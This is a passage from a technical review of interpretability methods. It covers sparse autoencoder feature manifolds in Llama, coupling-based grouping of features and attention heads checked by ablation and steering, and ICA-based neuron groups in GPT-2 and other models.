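$S$ is the small set of manifolds in use, and $m_i$ is a point on manifold $i$. An SAE also writes the activation as a sum, but each term is a fixed direction multiplied by a nonnegative number, so no single term can represent every position on the circle of days.

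An SAE tends to use more directions than it needs to reconstruct a curve. Suppose two features point at right angles in the plane of a circle of radius 1. To reconstruct the point on the circle halfway between them, each needs an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third feature pointing directly at that point needs an activation of only 1. Standard SAE training penalizes total activation, so the third feature lowers the loss even though the first two could already reconstruct the point.

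Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of features (*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, 2025). They worried that common manifolds could use up most of a dictionary. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct things. But when the toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after a few features. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case real networks resemble.

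### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features serves as a coordinate system for the whole manifold. The group has about as many features as the surrounding subspace has dimensions, so a circle needs about two. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and moving along it switches one feature off and the next one on. In dilution, several features fire at every point and the active set changes gradually, so the SAE uses many more features than in capture.

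Each arrangement should leave a different pattern in the couplings. Features that always fire together should have positive couplings, and features that replace one another should have negative ones. For a group $G$, Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \text{sign}(J_{ab})$$

A group of five features has ten pairs, so six positive and four negative couplings give $\rho = 0.2$.

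| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings inside it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the dimension of the subspace | Positive | Near +1 |
| Shattering | Much larger | Negative | Near −1 |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed | Near 0 |

A group of unrelated features, with couplings of zero, also has a $\rho$ of 0, so the score can identify dilution only if other evidence has already shown that the features belong together.

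The prediction for capture also has a complication, because the sign of the correlation depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group of directions with only positive activations can reach a cone but not a whole subspace. The smallest group that can cover a circle centred on zero therefore has three features, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each fires on two thirds of the circle, and each pair fires together on one third, which is less than the four ninths expected if they were independent. Even in this smallest group, the features are therefore negatively correlated among inputs that use the circle. All three are silent on other inputs, and the correlation becomes positive once those inputs make up more than a quarter of the data.

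### From firing patterns to groups

The procedure starts from an activity matrix with one column per SAE feature and has four steps.

1. Replace each activation with +1 if it is above zero and −1 otherwise.
2. Fit the fields and couplings by pseudolikelihood, with a penalty on complexity. A standard criterion that trades fit against the number of couplings sets the penalty's strength.
3. Divide the features into communities using the size of the couplings, $|J_{ab}|$, and ignoring their sign.
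4. Run principal component analysis on each community's activations, and keep the community if the variance drops sharply after the first few components, as it should for a low-dimensional shape.

For the third step they used the Louvain method, a common algorithm for finding communities in networks. It searches for the division that maximises the modularity

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{a,b}\left[|J_{ab}| - \frac{k_a k_b}{2m}\right]\delta(c_a,c_b)$$

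Here $k_a$ is the total size of feature $a$'s couplings, $2m$ is the sum of all the $k_a$, and $\delta(c_a,c_b)$ is 1 when features $a$ and $b$ are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_ak_b/2m$ is the coupling expected between $a$ and $b$ if each feature's total were distributed at random. The algorithm starts with every feature in its own community, moves features one at a time to other communities when this raises $Q$, then merges each community into a single node and repeats.

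The method ignores the sign of a coupling, so strong attraction and strong exclusion both count as links. This lets it find both captured and shattered manifolds, but it also links unrelated features just because they never occur together, such as one for French text and one for Python code.

Bhalla and colleagues chose couplings over raw co-activation because a feature that fires on nearly every input co-activates with all the others. In the pairwise model, the feature's field accounts for its high firing rate, so its couplings stay small. The model also removes correlations between two features that arise only through a third. It doesn't remove direct associations in the data, so if texts about temperature often mention seasons, features for the two concepts may have a real coupling even though they belong to different manifolds.

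A coupling also does not show that the network combines two features in its computation. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) built an SAE that learns products of features, such as "star" with "coffee" for "Starbucks". The strength of these learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together, while the covariance of ordinary SAE features had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

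The shortage of data on rarely active units also makes exclusion hard to detect. Two independent weekday features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together only about once in 100 million tokens. Shattering is therefore detectable only when the sample has enough inputs from the relevant manifold.

### A benchmark with known shapes

Nobody knows the true manifolds in a language model, so Bhalla and colleagues first tested the procedure on synthetic data. They made six versions of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), for a total of 48 instances. They rescaled every instance to the same average size and placed it in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each evaluation point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen instances, plus a little noise.

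They then trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, on two million such points. Each SAE had 512 dictionary features, and $k$ ranged from 3 to 25.

To measure capture, they kept only the few dictionary directions that best explained one instance's contribution and checked how much of that contribution the SAE still reconstructed. The SAE has captured a circle if the best two directions reconstruct it almost perfectly.

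Capture worked best at intermediate values of $k$. The couplings also gave the clearest groups in this range, at $k$ between about 8 and 16. At low $k$, several manifolds shared single features and the groups were faint. At high $k$, each manifold had so many overlapping features that its group split into pieces.

This range is unsurprising given the benchmark's design. The eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so a sum of four needs about 10.5. An SAE allowed roughly that many active features can have enough features for a full set of coordinates for every shape in the sum. With $k=3$, it has fewer active features than the sum has shapes, so it cannot give each shape even one feature of its own.

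Bhalla and colleagues conclude that couplings can recover manifolds even when the SAE has not captured them. The benchmark only partly supports this, because recovery was weaker at both extremes. Exclusion was also easier to detect in the benchmark than in a language model. Each instance appears in a twelfth of the points. If ten features divide an instance evenly, two independent features with the same firing rates would fire together about 69 times in a million points, so never seeing such a pair together would be strong evidence of exclusion.

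### Dilution in Llama's SAEs

For the main experiment, the team trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama's 32, using 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. They compared the standard and TopK types with JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold; BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit as an average over many tokens; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the team analyzed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations.

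None of the SAEs captured the manifolds compactly. When the researchers repeated the test from the benchmark, reconstruction improved as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the dimension of each manifold's subspace. They concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

Individual features behaved much like tuned neurons. A tuning curve plots a cell's average response against some property of the stimulus. A cell in the visual cortex may respond most to edges at one angle and less as the angle changes, and a place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Many such cells with overlapping curves together specify the angle or position. Llama's features overlapped in the same way. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, describes two of them in its plain-language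 account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A feature labelled as cold weather fires at one end of the temperature curve, and one labelled as extreme heat fires at the other.

The pattern in the features for years was less obvious. Some responded to a particular last digit, so their tuning curves peaked every ten years, while others marked the decade. Someone could describe one of these features correctly and still miss that the years form a helix.

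The team also compared the SAEs with one another. Their activations matched well on inputs from a single manifold, even though their dictionary directions matched poorly. This fits the earlier finding that groups of SAE features recur between training runs more reliably than single features do. Part of the agreement between activations is expected, because all the SAEs reconstruct the same model activations with fair accuracy and so must preserve most of their geometry.

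### Five measures of whether two features belong together

Each manifold is spread over many features, and the practical problem is to find those features without knowing the concept in advance. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between features. As a reference, they took three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and used labels to pick the three best features for each. A good measure should give high similarity within each group of three and low similarity between groups.

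| Measure | What it computes for features $a$ and $b$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coupling | $J_{ab}$, the direct link given all other features | Among the two clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | $P(b \text{ on} \mid a \text{ on})$ | Among the two clearest |
| Pointwise mutual information | $\ln\frac{P(a,b \text{ on})}{P(a \text{ on})\,P(b \text{ on})}$ | Neither among the clearest nor reported as a failure |
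| Pearson correlation | Correlation of activation strengths | Failed |
| Decoder cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between the two dictionary directions | Failed |

Conditional co-activation is the number of inputs on which both features fire, divided by the number on which the first one fires. It takes less computation than fitting a population model, and the fitted model did not clearly improve on it for these nine features.

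The test was too small to rank the two leading measures. Nine features have 36 pairs, of which nine are within a group. There are 280 ways to divide nine features into three groups of three, so a measure is unlikely to find the right one by luck. But two measures that both find it are tied, and the researchers used the pattern of similarities to judge how cleanly the groups were separated.

The choice of features also removed the main problem that couplings are meant to solve. A feature that fires on 90 percent of tokens has a conditional co-activation of 0.9 with every feature it is independent of, but a coupling of zero. Features selected for their close fit to days or colours are unlikely to fire that often. A full dictionary does contain features that fire that often, so couplings could have an advantage there. A test with hundreds of features, including some that are almost always on,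 would show whether they do.

The five competitors did not include the phi coefficient, an obvious candidate, which is the ordinary correlation of the features' on/off values. The couplings also used on/off values, whereas the Pearson correlation in the comparison used activation strengths. The phi coefficient adjusts for how often each feature fires and takes little more computation than counting. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) had already grouped SAE features by several measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient gave the groups that best matched the features' positions in activation space. Since the comparison left it out, Pearson correlation may have failed because it used activation strengths rather than because of a problem with correlation itself.

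Although cosine similarity failed here, Engels and colleagues used it to cluster dictionary directions and found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In their simpler version, two features are linked if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and a cluster is any set of features connected by a chain of links. Connecting a circle this way takes many features. With 24 spaced evenly around it, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the links can join the whole circle, but the similarity falls to 0.62 with seven features and −0.5 with three. The method may therefore have failed because picking only the top three features of each manifold removed the neighbours needed to form a chain.

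Bhalla and colleagues conclude more broadly that features belong to the same manifold because of when they fire, not the directions they point in. This is plausible for shattered manifolds, since features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. But using both firing patterns and directions may work better than using either alone, and the comparison did not test this.

### Searching without labels

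The team then ran the whole procedure on one BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 were active per token. Temperature, colours and political bias appeared as separate communities, although the procedure used no labels for them. The researchers could see a community's shape by projecting Llama's activations onto the space spanned by that community's dictionary directions. In tests on days and colours, this showed the geometry more faithfully than plotting the features' own activations.

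The search also found a manifold that nobody on the team had labelled. Its features concern epistemic uncertainty in scientific writing, and position along it corresponds to how much measurement error or imprecision the text describes. This is the study's best evidence that the search can find structure that people would miss by reading features one at a time, since they might notice several features about imprecision without realising that they were ordered. A probe could not have found the manifold without a label.

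The uncertainty manifold is a single example, and its interpretation depends on people inspecting the group of features and the texts that activate it. Running the same search on shuffled features, and comparing how many communities have a recognisable shape, would make the evidence stronger. So would repeating the search with conditional co-activation in place of couplings. If the uncertainty manifold still appeared, searching for groups would be enough to find it, without the fitted model.

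Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training possible but unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the co-activation pattern, and because couplings cannot group features well if the SAE has divided the manifold badly. They place Llama's SAEs in the dilution regime, where they say communities are least well defined. They describe the procedure as a workaround until better tools exist, and Goodfire also doubts that it is the most efficient route.

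Fel and colleagues prefer to build the groups into training. Their block-sparse featurizers replace single directions with blocks of several directions and limit how many blocks can be active at once. In a synthetic test of the same kind, a TopK SAE recovered about 53 percent of the variance of each manifold, while three block-sparse versions recovered 93 to 97 percent. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the individual neurons and SAE features that detect curves each respond to a narrow range of angles, but one block covered every angle. Most of this evidence comes from vision models. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), which adopts the terms shattering, dilution and compact capture, adds that building groups into a method does not ensure that training will gather a concept into a single group.

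### What steering has tested

Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs and observing the output. Bhalla and colleagues used it to check whether the manifolds affect what Llama writes. For temperature, they shifted one prompt's layer-19 activation step by step along the curve and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". They set up similar tests for ages, years, colours and days. In every case they derived the path from the principal components of activations for labelled prompts. The tests therefore concern the manifolds and did not use the SAE features or couplings.

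Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran a more detailed test on the same model. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each weekday at layer 28, and compared moving along it with moving in a straight line. Probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Distances along the curve also correlated better with distances between the model's output distributions than straight-line distances did (0.99 against 0.89 for weekdays, and 0.89 against 0.53 for months).

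A smooth response near the output does not show that the model treats every point on the curve as meaningful. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered the weekday circle at layer 2, and Llama's behaviour changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly between days. They also tested whether the gaps between days represent times of day. Steering halfway towards the next day shifted the hour that Llama predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large shift along a separate early-to-late direction moved it by one to two hours. After they subtracted the effect of the surrounding words, activations from ordinary text formed seven clusters with little between them.

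If the week is seven separate states arranged in a circle, an SAE with one feature per day captures the actual units but not their arrangement. This weakens days as an example of shattering, and days are one of the three concepts in the five-measure comparison. The objection may not extend to temperature and colour, which vary continuously, though Gupta and colleagues leave colour for future work.

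All three steering studies moved activations along paths built from labelled examples, so none tested a group of features identified from the couplings. The uncertainty manifold would be a good first group to test. If it does what its label suggests, moving an activation along it should change how precise a measurement Llama reports in a scientific passage without changing the passage's subject. The same shift built from a random group of equally active features should not have this effect.

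## Couplings between attention heads, checked by ablation

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) adapts Bhalla and colleagues' method to attention heads and adds an ablation test, which Bhalla and colleagues never ran on their groups of features. Xu grouped the heads of three language models by their couplings, zeroed one group at a time, and measured how the model's predictions changed. In two standard transformers, removing the chosen group raised the loss more than removing any of five random groups of the same size. In the third model, which has a different design, it did not. Xu concludes that co-activation can only be used to identify candidate circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a function together, and that ablation is needed to confirm them.

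### From attention weights to groups of heads

The two standard transformers are Pythia 1B, with 128 attention heads, and OLMo 1B, with 256, the same number as the third model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Xu gave the models two sets of 2,000 inputs. The synthetic inputs are strings of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A occurs again at the end, so the model should predict B. Researchers call this induction. The natural-text inputs, which come from Xu's earlier *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), stop at points where the next token has already appeared in the passage.

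The procedure has five steps.

1. For each input, record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any position when the model makes its prediction. A weight near 1 means that the head draws on a single position.
2. Mark the head as on for inputs above its own median and off for the rest.
3. Fit the couplings by pseudolikelihood.
4. Divide the heads into 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 clusters by spectral clustering. This method treats the sizes of the couplings as links in a network, uses the network's eigenvectors to place strongly linked heads near each other, and then clusters the resulting points.
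5. Keep the number of clusters that agrees best with a set of labels, and choose one cluster to ablate.

The labels come from what each head attends to, such as the first token, the previous token or its own position. Xu measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings pair by pair and is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in the two standard models.

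The couplings are computed without labels, but the last step uses them, so the search is only partly unsupervised. Xu chose the cluster with the best combination of size, strong internal couplings and purity (the share of its labelled heads that have the same label). The labels were sometimes sparse, and Xu reports a label for only one of the nine heads in one Pythia cluster. Xu also gives a size range of 4 to 12 heads for Pythia, but one of the Pythia clusters has 25.

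With 256 heads, the model has 32,896 fields and couplings, or about 16 for every input used to fit it, whereas the retinal model of 40 cells had many samples for every parameter. With so little data, individual couplings are unreliable, although clustering can average out some of the error.

Splitting at the median also removes the main reason for using couplings, which was to correct for units that are almost always on. In the two standard models, mutual information, which measures how well one head's state predicts another's without accounting for the remaining heads, agreed with the labels about twice as well as the couplings. Xu kept the couplings so that the results could be compared with those of Bhalla and colleagues, and did not ablate the groups that mutual information would have given.

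A high attention weight also doesn't necessarily mean that a head is doing anything useful. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu reports that 54 percent of Pythia's heads and 78 percent of OLMo's attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that language models show regardless of the text. Two such heads may count as active together even when neither is passing on much information about the text.

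### Five ablation tests

Xu ablated a head by setting its output to zero before the layer mixed the outputs of its heads. Zeroing part of the layer's output after the mixing can give poor estimates of how much each head matters. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that did this, and its estimates for GPT-2 small had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones.

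Xu measured loss, accuracy and the target logit. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a higher loss is worse. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the correct token ranks first. The target logit is the correct token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For each quantity, the z-score is the chosen group's effect minus the average effect of the five random groups, divided by the standard deviation among those five. A group passed if ablating it made all three quantities worse, at least one z-score exceeded 1.8 in absolute value, and no more than one random group raised the loss as much.

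The table shows each quantity before and after ablation, with z-scores in parentheses.

| Model and inputs | Heads removed | Loss | Accuracy | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | 9.47 → 11.33 (+1.8) | 1.0% → 0.25% (−2.0) | 2.56 → 0.99 (−2.7) |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | 9.92 → 12.61 (+2.1) | (−1.2) | 1.81 → 1.17 (−2.1) |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | 6.03 → 7.47 (+36.4) | 27.8% → 10.4% (−50.6) | 11.44 → 6.56 (−50.9) |
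| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | 5.96 → 6.01 (+2.0) | 27.9% → 21.1% (−9.9) | 12.19 → 9.19 (−52.5) |
| OLMoE, natural, one routing set | 22 in eight layers | 4.20 → 3.56 (−5.6) | down 1.7 points (−0.2) | down 1.52 (−3.0) |

Xu counts the first four as passes, though the second only as a weak one, and the last as a failure.

### The synthetic tests start near the floor

OLMo's accuracy of 1 percent on the synthetic inputs means 20 correct answers out of 2,000, and ablation reduced that to five. The correct answers come from a pool of 9,900 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a loss of 9.2. Both models had a higher loss than that even before ablation. After ablation, OLMo's loss was 11.33, which is higher than guessing evenly over its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give. It is therefore impossible to tell from these numbers whether ablation damaged induction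 specifically or caused general disruption.

Random ablations also have erratic effects at this level. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed nine random sets of heads from Pythia. The model's accuracy on synthetic induction was 4.05 percent before removal and ranged from 0.65 to 36 percent afterwards, and Xu found no consistent reason for the rise. Five random groups are too few to describe such a distribution.

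Xu calls the OLMo group minimal because removing its five heads raised the loss by 1.85, slightly more than removing all 16 heads in the layer did (1.78). But removing the five heads may already make the output so uninformative that removing more heads does little further damage.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* gives better evidence on the same five heads. Xu found exactly these five with a simpler method, looking for heads that attend to their own position, without fitting any couplings. OLMo could continue sequences such as the days of the week with 80.5 percent accuracy, and removing the five heads reduced this to zero. Removing five random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average over ten draws. The group therefore mattered more than other heads in the layer, but most of the damage came from disturbing the first layer at all.

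### Natural text: large z-scores and a misleading logit

The damage to OLMo on natural text is much clearer. The loss rose by 1.44, and accuracy fell from 27.8 to 10.4 percent, about 350 fewer correct answers. Ablating each of the five random groups slightly lowered the loss.

The z-score of 36 exaggerates the strength of this result. The random groups happened to have very similar effects, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.69 in the synthetic OLMo test. With the larger standard deviation, the same effect would have a z-score of about 2.3. Xu acknowledges that the small spread among the controls inflates the score.

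The control results probably varied little because Xu drew the random heads from the whole model, so on average only about one in ten came from layers 0 and 1, where all the chosen heads are. A fairer комparison would use random heads from the same layers, as Xu did in the synthetic tests, because removing heads from the first layer can do a lot of damage whichever ones they are. The result shows that OLMo depends on some of these ten heads, but not that selecting heads by their couplings gives a more important group than selecting them at random from the same layers.

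More random draws would also help. When none of $B$ random groups matches the chosen one, Huang's formula gives a p-value of $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.17 for five groups. Huang checked five GPT-2 heads that had looked important on a separate half of the data against 1,000 random draws from the same layers, and none of the draws matched those heads. But the evidence that the heads were specific to the copying task weakened in a larger run, where the p-value rose from 0.078 to 0.274.

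In Pythia, the loss rose by only 0.05 while the target logit fell by 3.0. Xu attributes the gap to redundancy. On this account, the group matters for the correct token, but later layers rebuild enough of its contribution to keep the overall prediction roughly intact. Xu therefore recommends the target logit as the main indicator. The definition of the loss suggests a simpler explanation:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{target}}$$

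Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Subtracting 3 from every logit lowers the target logit by 3 but leaves every probability unchanged. In Pythia, the first term fell by 2.95, so nearly all of the drop in the target logit was shared with competing tokens. In OLMo, 3.44 of the 4.88 drop was shared. The z-score of −52.5 therefore mostly measures a shift that doesn't affect the predictions.

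A shared shift does not affect accuracy, because it leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. Pythia's accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, a loss of about 136 correct answers. The group affects which token Pythia ranks first, but the evidence does not show that later layers compensate for the ablation.

### The mixture-of-experts failure

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of 64 small networks called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. On synthetic inputs, OLMoE's clusters agreed with the labels about as well as the other models' clusters did, with an index of 0.193. On natural text, the index fell to 0.006, no better than chance.

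Xu suspected that heads co-activate in different ways depending on which experts are active, so that pooling all the inputs averages the patterns away. To test this, Xu described each input by its routing weights, one for each expert in each of the 16 layers, and grouped inputs with similar routing into four sets. Separate fits to the four sets gave indices of 0.191, 0.083, 0.018 and 0.008.

The best of four fits may look good by luck, so Xu built a null distribution by splitting the same 2,000 inputs into four sets at random, repeating the fitting and clustering, and recording the best of the four indices. Over ten repetitions, the best index averaged 0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.035, and the highest was 0.151. The routing result was 3.05 standard deviations above the average.

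This null rightly repeats the selection of the best set, which alone raised the index from 0.006 to 0.085. But ten partitions cannot give a p-value below 0.09 by Huang's formula. The random sets also had about 500 inputs each, while the successful routing set had 637 and two of the unsuccessful ones had only 408 and 414. These differences could matter because a regression with 255 weights can usually fit even random on/off labels perfectly if it has fewer than about 500 inputs. Random partitions with the same sizes as the routing sets would remove the doubt about size.

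Xu then clustered the heads again using only the 637 inputs and ablated a group of 22. The loss fell from 4.20 to 3.56 on those inputs and from 7.65 to 6.40 on the others. Ablating random groups also lowered the loss, but only by 0.08 and 0.20. Xu concludes that the group mostly adds noise, and adds less of it on the 637 inputs than on the others.

The other two measures fit this account less well. On the 637 inputs, the target logit fell by 1.52, which is damage by Xu's own criterion, although Xu describes it as a change in the wrong direction. The loss improved because the logits of competing tokens fell even more, which can happen when ablation makes a model less confident in wrong answers. On the other inputs, a loss of 7.65 means the correct token typically had a probability of about 1 in 2,100, so the model had plenty of misplaced confidence to reduce. Accuracy changed little, falling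 by 1.7 points on the 637 inputs and rising by 1.2 on the rest.

The stronger evidence against the group is that ablating it hurt accuracy on the 637 inputs no more than ablating random groups did. Even a real improvement in accuracy would not have shown that the heads have no function. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu removed the heads in OLMoE that attend to the previous token, and accuracy rose by 26 points on a task about who received an object but fell by 58 points on continuing sequences.

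This case is a limited counterexample because the null tested whether the clustering as a whole agreed with the labels, and only two of the 22 ablated heads had labels. The case shows that a clustering can beat a null distribution without every group in it being important. It is weaker evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general, since Xu tested one group in one such model and did not ablate a group from OLMoE's synthetic inputs, where the couplings had worked without any splitting.

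### Attention patterns and participation ratio during training

Xu also used ablation to check two other signals that take little compute, this time at earlier points in training. Selectivity is how many times more attention a head gives to its target, such as the first token, than to a typical position. Xu labels a head once its selectivity exceeds 30. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a head's output fills across inputs, and Xu uses a variant based on entropy. For each test, Xu took the heads that have a given label in the finished model and ablated them in an earlier checkpoint.

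| Model and training so far | Final label of heads | Selectivity | Participation ratio | z, loss | z, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.5 billion tokens | First token | 1.0 | 10.5 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Previous token | 74 | 32 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia, 2 billion | First token | 3.1 | 12.2 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo, 2 billion | First token | 0.6 | 11.4 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 419 billion | First token | 29.6 | 37.9 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
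| OLMoE, 838 billion | First token | 187 | 31.7 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

In OLMo, the heads that later became first-token heads mattered for accuracy before they began attending to the first token. In Pythia, the previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern and a high participation ratio, but removing them did no damage. Participation ratio also did not distinguish Pythia's first-token heads at 0.5 billion tokens from the same heads at 2 billion, although ablating them did clear harm only at 2 billion. In OLMoE, selectivity rose sixfold between the last two checkpoints, but the effect of ablation on accuracy hardly changed.

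Xu describes the OLMo case as function before form. The ablation shows that the heads were useful at that point, but not that they already had the same role as in the finished model.

The previous-token heads may have formed before anything used their output. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that removing such heads from the fully trained models almost eliminates synthetic induction, because induction heads rely on their output. Induction heads form within roughly the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training, and for Pythia, one billion tokens is about 0.3 percent of training. Xu does not settle on a cause.

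The evidence for each direction of the mismatch comes mainly from one or two checkpoints, again with five random groups per test. The result also depends on how damage is measured, because the damage in OLMo and in the later OLMoE checkpoints would not show up in the loss alone. Still, one clear mismatch in each direction is enough to show that neither signal can replace an ablation.

### Whether the heads matter as a group

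None of the five tests compared the damage from removing a whole group of heads with the damage from removing each head separately. A group could pass because it contains one or two important heads, which an ordinary head-by-head search would find. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes this comparison for a small model that had to recall a code word. Removing four heads separately lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, a total of 37, while removing them together lowered it by 69. Single ablations therefore underestimate these heads' joint effect, but Xu found the heads by how their participation ratios changed during training rather than by couplings. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. also found that a head's role in Llama 3 models depends on other heads.

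The type of ablation also matters for a method based on couplings, because couplings reflect only how heads' outputs vary around their averages. Zeroing a head removes both this variation and the average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. Replacing each head's output with its average would test more directly whether the shared variation matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the choice of replacement changed a result: an advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement activations came from other inputs, but it disappeared when they were zero.

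Xu's main conclusion still holds despite these objections, because heads can co-activate without sharing a function, and only an intervention can show whether they share one. The natural-text tests also show that groups found through couplings can contain heads that the two standard models need. This is one researcher's work on three models of about a billion active parameters. It does not establish that couplings find better groups than mutual information or a simple attention measure, that standard and mixture-of-experts models differ in this respect, or that the heads in any of the five groups work together.

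## Groups of units found by independent components and by synergy

Researchers borrowed independent component analysis (ICA) and information decomposition from brain imaging to study language models. ICA splits a recording into a few underlying signals and picks out the units that follow each one. Information decomposition measures how much information two units provide together that neither provides alone. Removing the units that these methods select damages language models, sometimes severely. But the studies did not compare these methods with simpler ways of selecting units, such as by output size or layer, so they have not shown that the damage depends on how the units vary together.

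### Separating mixed signals

Functional MRI tracks activity in many small regions of the brain at once. Neuroscientists who apply ICA to it assume that several networks are active at the same time and that each region's signal is a weighted sum of theirs. In a language model, neurons take the place of regions and tokens take the place of moments in time. The activity of neuron $i$ at token $t$ is then

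$$x_i(t) = \sum_k a_{ik}\,s_k(t), \qquad \text{or} \qquad X = AS$$

Here $s_k(t)$ is the strength of source $k$ at token $t$, and $a_{ik}$ is how strongly that source drives neuron $i$. ICA estimates both $A$ and $S$ from the recorded $X$ alone by assuming that the sources are independent and not normally distributed.

A small example shows why the distribution matters. Two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two neurons carry $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. The neurons are uncorrelated, so principal component analysis cannot separate the sources. But the neurons are still dependent, because exactly one of them is zero at any time. The average fourth power is 1 for each source and 2 for each neuron, compared with 3 for a normal variable with the same variance. Mixing independent signals generally makes them look more normal, so ICA searches for the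 weighted sums that look least normal.

The usual algorithm, FastICA, has four steps.

1. Subtract each neuron's mean and transform the data into signals $z$ that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
2. Start from random weights $w$ and repeatedly replace them with $E[z\,g(w^\top z)] - E[g'(w^\top z)]\,w$, rescaled to length 1, until they stop changing. The function $g$ is often the hyperbolic tangent.
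3. Find the other components in the same way, keeping their weights at right angles to one another.
4. Convert the weights back into $A$, and assign the neurons with large entries $a_{ik}$ to group $k$.

Classical ICA finds at most as many sources as there are neurons. Barez and colleagues point out that a language model probably has more features than neurons, and that its features may not be independent.

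### Masking and keeping groups of neurons

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied FastICA to the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B. To test whether groups recur, they extracted ten template groups from 100 pooled texts, then analysed another 100 texts individually. They counted two groups as a match if more than a fifth of the neurons in either group were in both. Two groups of 30, for example, had to share more than ten. Across news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code, GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen 648 and ChatGLM 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models have finer functional groups than ten components can show.

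GPT-2 has 9,216 of these neurons, and after fine-tuning it sorted news articles by topic with 86.1 percent accuracy. Masking one group of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 57.5 percent. Masking any one of three other groups, with 15 to 55 neurons each, lowered it to between 66 and 70 percent, and masking any one of the remaining six lowered it by at most 2.2 points. Masking all ten groups together, less than 2 percent of the neurons, lowered accuracy to 55.6 percent, while masking a random 15 percent of the neurons lowered it to 84.9 percent.

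In the two larger models, masking ten groups reduced most scores to zero or nearly zero. Qwen scored exactly zero on judging whether film reviews were positive, where guessing would be right about half the time. The model had therefore stopped producing usable answers, a more general failure than losing the ability to judge sentiment. Liu and colleagues report the random control only for GPT-2.

The damage in GPT-2 may come from a few neurons with unusually large outputs. The ten groups have 366 members but fewer than 185 different neurons, so many neurons belong to more than one group. Masking all ten groups also did barely more damage than masking the most damaging group alone. Delisle and Tan found that a few very large activations can account for nearly all the variance in a layer, and extracting only ten components usually begins by keeping the ten directions with the most variance.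 A random 15 percent of neurons would include any given one of these neurons only 15 percent of the time, so masking the same number of neurons with the largest outputs would be a better control.

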